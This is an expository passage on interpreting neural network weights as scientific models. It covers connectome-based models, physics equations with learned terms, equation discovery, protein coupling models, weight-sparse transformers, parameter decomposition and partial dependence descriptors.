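A connectome also leaves less to fit when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated this with networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied the wiring of each network, trained the unknown values on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. When they also supplied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the median correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

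Researchers often test whether wiring matters by comparing a model with the real wiring to one with shuffled wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that almost any wiring with the same numbers and strengths of connections amplifies signals about as much as a fly larva's wiring, though the signals' routes depend on the exact connections.

The outcome of such a comparison can also depend on values that nobody has measured. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) models the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns about odours, using 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured parameters. For one set of connections, the real wiring's accuracy was 0.09 higher than a shuffled version's when each used its own best parameters, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with independent data from flies.

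The result depended on which cell subtypes respond to an odour. Imaging suggests that one subtype makes up about 44% of the responding cells, and the model with the real wiring failed to learn when it used that share. Liu attributes the failure to the model rather than to the fly's wiring. Other conclusions were more robust, including that learning benefits from separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment.

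### Known equations with a learned term

Physicists often know most of an equation. They can keep that part and train a network to supply only what is missing. For a falling body, gravity might be known and air resistance unknown:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - D(v)$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared, and $D(v)$ is the deceleration from air resistance, which a small network calculates. Training the network means solving the equation numerically, comparing the resulting speeds with measured ones and adjusting the weights. The weights still have no physical counterpart, but the network's output is a physical quantity that can be measured. For example, a physicist could check $D(5)$, the deceleration at 5 metres per second, in a wind tunnel.

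Such a network is interpretable by Rowan and Doostan's definition, which requires a learned model either to follow from basic physical principles or to represent an empirical component of a model that does. Their example is the strain energy density, the energy a material stores when it is deformed. One group had learned a formula for it that nests several exponentials inside a logarithm, and nobody could understand the formula's behaviour at a glance. Rowan and Doostan still call the formula interpretable, and would say the same of a dense network in its place, because the strain energy density has a clear role in the theory of materials.

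The learned term loses its clear meaning if the known part also contains numbers that have to be fitted. If training can also adjust $g$, for example, raising $g$ by 1 and $D(v)$ by 1 at every speed leaves all predictions the same. In 2021 Yuan Yin, Vincent Le Guen and colleagues proposed choosing the smallest learned term that still fits the data, so that the known physics explains as much as possible. Under certain conditions, this leaves only one way to divide the prediction between the known and learned terms.

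A unique answer can still be wrong. Suppose the true air resistance is $0.2v^2$ and the measured speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 6 metres per second. Choosing the learned term with the smallest mean square then gives a $g$ of 7.4 and an air resistance of −2.4 at rest, which would mean that still air pushes a motionless body downwards. The researcher can get the correct values by instead requiring $D(0) = 0$, since air does not resist a body at rest.

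### Replacing the weights with a formula

Equation discovery does without a network's weights in the final model. The best-known method, SINDy (short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics"), dates from 2016 and starts from a list of candidate terms that the researcher chooses. For the falling body these might be

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = c_0 + c_1 v + c_2 v^2 + c_3 v^3$$

The program fits the coefficients by regression, sets the small ones to zero and fits the rest again. With good data, this leaves $9.8 - 0.2v^2$. Symbolic regression searches a wider range of formulas. It usually builds many formulas from basic operations, then repeatedly alters and recombines those that fit best.

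These methods also need suitable data. If all the measured speeds lie between 5 and 6 metres per second, the formula $15.85 - 2.2v$ agrees with the true one to within 0.05 metres per second squared. Both formulas have two terms, so we can't find the true one by choosing the shorter. But for a body at rest, the wrong formula gives an acceleration of 15.85 metres per second squared instead of 9.8.

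In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation. They first trained a network on 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, planets and moons. They built Newton's laws of motion into the network, but it had to learn the law of gravitation and the masses. Symbolic regression then turned the learned force into the familiar formula, in which $m_1$ and $m_2$ again stand for masses.

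Even here, the orbits determine the masses only relative to one another, because doubling every mass and halving $G$ would not change any orbit. To find the Earth's mass in kilograms, physicists also need a laboratory measurement of the attraction between objects of known mass, such as the one Henry Cavendish made with lead balls in the 1790s.

Whether a correct formula also explains anything is a further question. Rowan and Doostan imagine that a program has discovered how far a beam bends, $u$, under a force $F$:

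$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

An engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a long way, because the engineer already knows about both effects. The same formula would have no such interpretation if $F$ were the hours a student spends studying and $u$ the student's test score relative to the average.

Rowan and Doostan give the historical example of Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were short and accurate, though nobody could explain why they held until Newton derived them about 70 years later. They still see a use for short formulas, because someone may eventually derive them from physical principles, which is hard to imagine for the equations of a deep network.

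This is a different standard from elementwise representation. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period $T$ to the size of its orbit $a$:

$$T^2 = k\,a^3$$

Both variables had obvious counterparts in Kepler's time, and astronomers could measure them. The constant $k$ was just a number that fitted all the planets. Newton's theory later showed that $k$ depends on the mass of the Sun.

### Couplings between positions in a protein

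In one kind of protein model, researchers fit up to millions of parameters to data, and the largest ones correspond to physical contacts within the protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Related proteins in different species usually fold alike even though many of their residues differ. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one may do harm unless the other changes too, so the two positions tend to vary together.

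Pairwise models of proteins use this pattern. They generalise the Ising model, with which physicists describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence each other. For a protein with residues $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the model gives the probability

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big)$$

The number $h_i(a_i)$ describes how common a residue is at position $i$, the coupling $J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$ describes how well two residues go together at positions $i$ and $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers fit the model using only sequences, not the protein's shape.

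The couplings are more informative than correlations. Suppose there are three positions with two possible residues each, coded as 1 and −1, and that position 2 touches the other two, with a coupling of 1 to each. Positions that touch then have a correlation of 0.76. Positions 1 and 3 do not touch, but they still have a correlation of 0.58. With enough sequences, the fitted model gives them a coupling of zero, because the other two couplings already explain their correlation. If the data left out position 2, the model would give positions 1 and 3 a false coupling of 0.66, much as omitting a variable distorted the effect of tutoring.

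Martin Weigt and colleagues used this approach in 2009 to find contacts between bacterial proteins. In 2011 Faruck Morcos and colleagues tested it on many protein families, and for most, the strongest couplings reproduced the overall pattern of contacts. The same year, Debora Marks and colleagues calculated the shapes of 15 proteins from such couplings. Over most of each protein, the typical error in residue positions was 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms, less than half a millionth of a millimetre.

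The data do not determine every coupling. A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs of positions. With 20 amino acids and a symbol for gaps, each pair has 400 independent couplings, which makes about two million, often fitted to only thousands of sequences. Moving amounts between the $h$ and the $J$ terms can also leave every probability unchanged, which is another parameter symmetry. Researchers therefore adopt a standard form, penalise large values and combine the 400 couplings of each pair into a single score. The sequences can determine the highest scores fairly well even when the individual couplings remain uncertain.

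Some high scores have other causes. Two positions may touch only when two copies of the protein join, or may vary together because the species inherited both residues from a common ancestor. Structural biologists can recognise many such cases by comparing the scores with shapes measured by experiment. Neural networks such as AlphaFold now predict those shapes far more accurately, but nobody can look up a contact between two residues in a single AlphaFold weight.

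## Making weights readable by sparse training or decomposition

Biologists can copy the wiring of a fly's brain into a network, but English and computer code have no known wiring diagram, so researchers who study language models look for readable weights in other ways. Some train networks in which almost every weight is zero, leaving few connections to explain. Others split the weights of a trained dense network into simpler parts. Both approaches have produced weights or parts whose role a person can describe, mostly in models far smaller than those in common use.

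### Training with few connections

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share of weights they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They still calculated gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight could return if an update made it larger than one of those kept.

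Sparsity also discourages the network from packing features together, because spreading a feature over many numbers takes many connections, and few are available. The designers can widen the network without adding non-zero weights, which leaves more room for each feature to have its own place. Leo Gao adds in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure that a network has no interference weights.

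To test whether the sparse models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each task. The nodes of a circuit are individual units and the places where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list of numbers. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. The researchers gave each node a switch and trained the switches with a penalty for wrong answers and another for every node left on. They froze each switched-off node at its average activation, so it carried no information about the particular input.

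The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only a circuit's nodes, the models became much worse at the tasks.

Deleting weights from a network after training doesn't have the same effect, at least in one image classifier. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes a vision transformer whose circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights after 70% of the network's weights were deleted, and about 9 times fewer after 90% were. But this is roughly the reduction one would expect if every part of the network lost the same share of its weights. The circuits' share of the remaining weights didn't shrink, and they contained slightly more nodes than before.

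### How a sparse network closes a string

A string in Python is a piece of text between quotation marks. It can begin with a single or a double mark and must end with the same kind. One of the sparse models does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges, in two steps:

1. An early feed-forward block contains two units that respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
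2. A later attention head uses the signal from the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the signal from the second unit to the end of the string. A positive number there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single mark more likely.

Each of the nine weights has a role one can state in a sentence. The two units and the attention head's two channels have 41 connections, so the remaining 32 serve other purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes respond to in ordinary code, only some kept exactly the same meaning.

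Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too. The researchers predicted errors from the circuit and then observed them in the complete network, which is better evidence than a plausible story about the weights.

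The main disadvantage of sparse training is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed width, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect sparse models will never match the most capable dense ones.

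The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task worked less well, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

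### Circuits that the network does not use

A circuit that can perform a task may not be the one the complete network uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked understandable. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95% of the answers right, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she".

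Pruning can also change how the network performs a task. One attention head looked back at the name to choose the pronoun in the original model, but attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit. This worked only because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names. One node separated questions from statements in a pruned circuit but not in the original model.

The most serious failure appeared on new sentences. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy. Many of those produced circuits that used only the second name, a shortcut that fails when both people have the same gender. The complete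 model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut.

Part of the explanation is that a transformer rescales each token's list of numbers before using it. Once pruning has removed most contributions to the list, the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. A circuit that contributes little in the full network can then determine the answer alone. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger, but not all of them became more faithful.

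Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. With averages, even choosing the right pronoun took about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. This criticism applies less to the predictions about long lists, because the researchers tested them on the unpruned model.

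### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test each weight in the complete network, without pruning. They ablate one weight, compare the model's predictions on a body of text with and without it, and collect the places where the predictions differ most. A language model reads these places and writes 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description is a short computer test, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

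To score a description, the researchers ablate the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the description holds. The share of the damage that this repairs is called the recovery. Restoring the weight only where the description does not hold should repair almost nothing, and the share it does repair is called the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1-\text{inverse})$$

and a weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75. If restoring a weight at the described places repairs 90% of the damage and restoring it elsewhere repairs 15%, the score is 0.85. A description such as "any token" would repair all the damage without being informative, so the researchers reject descriptions that hold at more than half of all positions. The description about *import* and *from* belongs to a real weight in the sparse Python model, and it had a recovery of 100% and an inverse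 of 0%.

The share of non-zero weights that pass depends strongly on how one tests the descriptions:

| Model | Scored on the text used to write the description (%) | Scored on new text (%) | Strictest criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
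| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A description can fit the text it came from by accident, so the figures in the first column are too high. Testing the description on one sample of new text rules out some accidental fits, but a weight can still pass by luck. Under the strictest criterion, the description's average score on ten further samples must meet the threshold and be reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation between weights' scores was consistent from one sample to the next, compared with 85% to 90% in the sparse models.

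Examining single weights can reveal more than examining the unit they feed. One unit in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights, different ones of which matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. In the stories model, a unit responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raise its activation for those verbs, while others lower it for verbs of thought such as "believed".

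By the strictest criterion, 85% of the non-zero weights fail even in the best model. Some of them may have a clear role that the allowed descriptions can't express. For example, one weight helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. Its best score was −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when descriptions could refer to the previous eight tokens. The choice of language model also changes the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models stay in the same order. All these rates are for weights in feed-forward blocks.

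A successful description identifies the inputs on which a weight matters but not what the weight does there. For example, the test about *import* and *from* doesn't show whether the weight makes the name of a software library more likely or something else less likely.

### Splitting a dense matrix into parts

Since sparse training is so expensive, another group of researchers keeps the dense network and looks for a better way to write down its weights. Their method, parameter decomposition, expresses the weights as a sum of parts. A small matrix shows why this can help:

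$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The part made of twos adds the two inputs, and the other part takes the difference between them. Suppose the inputs are always either equal, like 1 and 1, or opposite, like 1 and −1. For equal inputs the difference is zero, so one can remove the part that calculates it and still get the correct output, which is 4 and 4 for inputs of 1 and 1. For opposite inputs one can remove the part made of twos. Each part has one role, but the weight of 3 in the corner has no role of its own, because 2 of it belongs to the sum and 1 to the difference.

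Both parts have rank one, which means that a part is the product of two lists of numbers, $U$ and $V$:

$$U V^\top$$

The part takes a weighted sum of its input, using the numbers in $V$, and adds the result to the output in the proportions given by $U$. One can split any matrix into such parts in infinitely many ways. Parameter decomposition looks for a split in which only a few parts are needed to process each input.

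*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. Each part had a value for every weight in the network. The parts were trained to add up to the original weights, to reproduce the network's output on any given input with only a few of them, and to be simple, meaning that each used few directions and few layers. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part influenced the output, and kept only the most influential parts.

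They tested the method on toy networks where they knew the right answer. In networks that store several features in fewer numbers, it found one part for each feature. For example, the two-feature network described earlier has the weights 1 and −1, which split into (1, 0) and (0, −1). When only the first feature is active, removing the second part does not change the output. But each part contains as many numbers as the whole network, so storing a thousand parts would take a thousand times as much memory.

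A second version, from later in 2025, used much smaller parts, each rank-one and confined to a single matrix. It also replaced the gradient estimates with random ablations. These tested whether a part could be removed, fully or halfway, without making a difference, as should be possible if the part does not matter for an input.

### Importance values and masks

The version from 2026 also searches for the most damaging ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it to decompose a complete language model at the company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as

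$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave over, so the sum always matches the original matrix exactly. A separate neural network examines the model's activations and gives each part an importance value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token in a text. The method then multiplies each part by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A part with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere between, and the model's predictions should not change. The remainder $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant.

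Switching off all the unimportant parts together isn't enough, because two parts can have opposite effects, like the two paths in the small network earlier. If these effects cancel, removing both parts changes nothing, although removing either one alone would. A method that only removed them together would classify both as unimportant. It could even create a separate part for every text in the training data, each producing the right output for that text alone, which would form a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. Masks prevent this by switching some of the irrelevant parts back on, which would spoil the output. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspects that similar cancellations let pruning find false circuits.

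Training adjusts the parts and the importance values together to reduce a weighted sum of five penalties:

| Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under the most damaging masks that a search can find |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random masks |
| Importance | High importance values, so that few parts matter for each token |
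| Frequency | Parts that matter for very many tokens |
| Remainder | A large difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts |

For the adversarial penalty, a program adjusts the numbers $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the predictions as bad as possible. It has to use the same values across different texts. If it could choose new values for each text, it could add up the slight interference from many unused parts, and the method would have to count all those parts as important.

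The importance penalty sums $g_c^{\,p}$ over all parts and tokens. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the parts that matter.

This count alone would not separate two unrelated jobs that had ended up in the same part, since one part or the other would still be needed each time. The frequency penalty favours splitting them. For a part that matters fully for $n$ tokens in a batch, it is proportional to

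$$n \log_2(1+n)$$

One part that matters for 1,000 tokens costs about 9,970, while two parts that matter for 500 tokens each cost about 8,970 together.

### What the parts of a language model do

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, splitting 24 matrices that contain about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, matter at each position in a text.

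To check how much of the model the parts capture, the researchers measured its loss with different parts switched on. They also worked out how far into training the original model had reached the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of the original training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27 |
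| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12 |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9 |

All the parts together almost reproduce the model. With only the parts that supposedly matter, the model's perplexity rises from about 15 to 19, and it predicts no better than the original did after 12% of its training. The 205 parts therefore account for much of what the model does, but not for a good deal of what it learned later.

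The decomposition also contains roughly as many numbers as the original matrices. Each part has 1,536 or 3,840, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 parts have between 15 and 38 million. The advantage is that one can examine 205 parts at a time instead of all the weights. But the network that selects those parts is dense, and nobody has explained its weights. Judging by its published dimensions, it has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model.

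Many parts respond to recognisable kinds of text. In the second layer's attention block, one part responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be". Both are spread over several attention heads, which would make them hard to find by studying one head at a time. When a language model was asked to pick the odd example out of a set, it did about as well with these parts as with the features of transcoders. Some parts still mix unrelated things, such as female names and scientific text in one case.

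The number of parts in use seems to reflect something about the model and not just the method's settings. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in every case. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features regardless of how many they had.

Editing a part by hand is a more practical test of whether people understand it. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its $U$ with numbers that raise the score of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked and mostly did not affect other uses of the colon, a result that changing one entry of the original matrix could not have achieved.

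For comparison, they made the same change by fine-tuning a small addition to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, fine-tuning disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it was better on both measures. The researchers acknowledge choosing emoticons because the model has a few parts devoted almost entirely to them.

### Six parts or 150

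After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that could make this prediction, and found six. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next position, and the other two detect a verb that often precedes a pronoun like "her". With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

This explanation is badly incomplete. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but the model also needs parts that suppress other words. Leaving on the most damaging combination of the other parts lowers the probability of "her" below 0.0005. When the researchers required the explanation to hold under such combinations, it grew to 150 parts, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. They suspect that much of the work that finds small circuits by ablation has the same problem.

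The decomposition as a whole also fails under a longer search for damaging masks. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the masked model gives the same probabilities as the original and increases the more they differ.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than one that guesses at random, although the search changed only parts that the method had classified as unimportant.

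Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no decomposition can be expected to resist every search, because a strong enough one can always exploit faint interference between unused parts. They don't know how much resistance is enough, but think their decomposition should have more. Until someone settles this, the figure of 205 depends on the strength of the search used to test it.

The method is also expensive to apply to larger models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, propose a cheaper alternative that approximates a trained matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

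$$W \approx AB$$

Another method replaces a weight matrix with two sparse ones, which places a row of new units between the input and the output, each with only a few connections on either side. Fitting the two matrices takes less than 1% of the data that competing methods use, and a cruder version needs none. The method has been used to replace single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. At equal loss, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or from a modified form of adversarial decomposition. When all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, were replaced, the errors of the separate approximations added up, so the remaining non-zero values had to be trained further.

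Yan and colleagues rank the new units by their estimated effect on the answer and keep the top ones. This is less likely to produce false circuits than searching for the best-performing combination. But they freeze all the other units at once, and in the princess example this kind of test made six parts look sufficient.

### Roles in a network and counterparts in the world

Freiesleben and colleagues left open the possibility that long study of a network could reveal counterparts for its weights. The string-closing circuit comes close to providing an example. Its model predicts the Python code people write, in which a string ends with the same quotation mark that began it, and one unit in the circuit tracks which mark that was. The sizes of the circuit's nine weights still have no counterpart, because the rule has no exceptions and so has no strength for them to measure.

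The researchers could recognise the match because Python's rules are published. The same rules show that the bracket circuit does not match. In Python, the depth of a list is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed, regardless of the list's length. The network uses an average that shrinks as the list grows. Its weights are readable, but they implement a shortcut that often gives the right answer rather than the actual rule for nesting.

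Diseases and the weather have no published list of rules to compare a network with. Suppose a sparse network predicts heart disease and contains a unit that responds only when two substances in the blood are both high. A doctor could then say how the network uses the blood test, but would need an experiment to find out whether the two substances act together in the body. Researchers likewise needed an experiment to test the role of the gene *MDM4* after P-NET ranked it highly. The experiments on sparse training and parameter decomposition described here all used toy networks or models of text or code. Bushnaq and colleagues name biological models among those they would like to decompose next.

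Sparse training can make a network misleading where a dense one is not. In the invented school, the equations $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $-x_1$ give the same predictions if the number of topics not understood is always twice the hours of tutoring. Sparse training will select $-x_1$ because it needs only one weight. That weight is easy to read, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of tutoring, and the model leaves out the topics.

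## Learning about a phenomenon from the model as a whole

Scientists can also study the function that the weights compute together, without explaining the weights themselves. A network's inputs and output stand for measurable things, so the function that connects them can describe a real relationship even if no part of the calculation does. Freiesleben and colleagues call this holistic representation, because only the model as a whole represents aspects of the phenomenon. Parameter symmetries do not affect this approach, since they leave the function unchanged.

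### What training makes a network approximate

The loss function determines which aspect of the phenomenon a network approximates. Consider all the students who share the same recorded characteristics $x$. Their mathematics grades $Y$ still differ, because the records leave out much of what matters. If a model predicts the number $c$ for all of them, its expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X = x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] - c\big)^2$$

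No model can reduce the first term, which is the variance of the grades among these students. The second term is zero when $c$ equals their average grade, which statisticians call the conditional expectation of $Y$ given $x$. A network trained on squared error therefore approximates this average for every combination of inputs, and the average is a fact about students. The forecast of 5 mm of rain for each of two neighbouring towns was also a conditional expectation. No single day could match that forecast, but it was the right average over many such days.

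Models trained with other losses estimate other quantities. The last column of the table gives the best prediction for three students with identical characteristics whose grades are 8, 9 and 16, if the pass mark is 10.

| Loss | Optimal prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 11 |
| Absolute error | Median | 9 |
| Share of wrong classifications | Most probable class | Fail |
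| KL divergence between actual and predicted probabilities | Probability of each class | Fail 2/3, pass 1/3 |

The usual loss for language models has the same optimum as the KL divergence, so a language model approximates the probability of each possible next token.

The optimal predictor is the function that makes the best possible prediction for every input. A trained network only approximates it, and the network's test error does not measure how closely, because even the optimal predictor makes errors when students with the same recorded characteristics get different grades.

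### From a question about students to an answer

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that scientists begin with a question about the phenomenon, not with the model. They describe five steps and apply them to the grades network.

The first step is to write the question as a formula. The researcher in the example wants to know how skill in mathematics is related to skill in Portuguese. She turns this into the average mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$, or $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$.

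Next she checks whether the optimal predictor could answer the question at all. The optimal predictor $m$ gives the expected mathematics grade for a complete list of characteristics, while her question mentions only one of them. She can get from one to the other by averaging over the remaining characteristics:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X) \mid X_p\big]$$

Suppose three quarters of the students with a Portuguese grade of 12 are rarely absent, and $m$ predicts a mathematics grade of 11 for them and 7 for the rest. The answer for a Portuguese grade of 12 is then $0.75 \times 11 + 0.25 \times 7 = 10$. So the question is identifiable if she also knows how the other characteristics are distributed among students with each Portuguese grade. This step would fail with a network trained on absolute error, because such a network predicts medians, and medians alone do not determine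 the answer. For example, the grades 8, 9 and 16 have the same median as 8, 9 and 10 but a different mean.

In the third step she applies the same averaging to the trained network $\hat m$:

$$\mathrm{cPD}(x_p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat m(X) \mid X_p = x_p\big]$$

Freiesleben and colleagues call a rule like this a property descriptor. It must give the right answer for the optimal predictor, and it must be continuous, so that applying it to a network close to the optimal predictor gives nearly the right answer. This descriptor was already known as the conditional partial dependence plot.

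The fourth step is to estimate the descriptor from a limited number of students. The researcher averages the network's predictions over the $n_i$ records with a Portuguese grade of $i$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{cPD}}(i) = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{x:\,x_p = i} \hat m(x)$$

Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of the data, each with every Portuguese grade raised or lowered by 1, 2 or 3 points. This increases the number of records from 395 to 2,765. She justifies this by saying that a student's performance varies from day to day and that teachers mark inconsistently. The estimate depends on that judgement, because a student with a 12 now also counts as a student with a 15 whose other characteristics are the same.

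The resulting curve rises clearly only between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17, whereas the regression line had a slope of 0.77 everywhere. The researcher must quantify the uncertainty, which is the fifth step, before concluding that the relationship disappears at the extremes.

There are two sources of error. The network differs from the optimal predictor (model error), and the average covers a limited number of records (estimation error). To see how much both vary, she trains the network again on resampled data, recalculates the curve each time, and uses the variance of the results for a 95% confidence interval:

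$$\widehat{\mathrm{cPD}}(i) \pm t\,\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{cPD}}(i)\big]}$$

Here $t$ is a constant that depends on the confidence level. The interval is narrow for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students, so the flat ends of the curve may be artefacts. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error, which suggests that collecting data on additional weak and very strong students would reduce it more than averaging more carefully.

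These intervals assume that the training method is unbiased, which nobody can test. Unbiased means that if we trained networks on many new samples of students, the average of those networks would equal the optimal predictor. When equally accurate networks compute different functions, the interval widens, as it should. But if every training run flattens the curve in the same way, the runs produce similar curves and the interval is narrow around a wrong answer. Freiesleben and colleagues also warn that resampling the same 395 students can make the variance look smaller than it is.

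The researcher has both grades for every student, so she could answer this question without a network by averaging the mathematics grades directly. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against their method when a scientist can calculate the answer more reliably in another way. They recommend it mainly for cases where the inputs are easy to collect and the outcome is not, for example because it lies in the future. The network can then fill gaps in the outcome data.

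Other questions need other descriptors. To find out how much the Portuguese grade contributes to a prediction, one can compare the expected error of the best predictor with and without it. In the invented school, if the number of topics not understood is exactly twice the hours of tutoring, this contribution is zero for both variables, because each can replace the other. Another measure adds the variables in every possible order and averages how much each one reduces the error. It would split the reduction equally between tutoring and topics. Both results are correct answers to different questions, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues want scientists to write down the question first. They found no existing method for some questions, such as how much worse the prediction for one student would be without a certain variable.

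### Inputs that never occur

Many popular methods for interpreting networks change one input and leave the others alone. The ordinary partial dependence plot, for instance, gives all $N$ students in the data the same Portuguese grade $x_p$, keeps their other characteristics $x_{i,-p}$, and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x_p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat m(x_p,\, x_{i,-p})$$

This looks much like the conditional version, except that the average now includes combinations that rarely occur. The three pairs of coefficients that fitted the invented school equally well show how much this can matter. For each pair, the table gives the slope of both curves for hours of tutoring.

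| Coefficients of tutoring and topics | Ordinary partial dependence | Conditional partial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 101 and −51 | 101 | −1 |

The conditional curve describes the students, and it is the same for all three models because it uses only combinations of tutoring and topics that exist in the school. The ordinary curve depends on each model's predictions for students who do not exist, which the data do not constrain.

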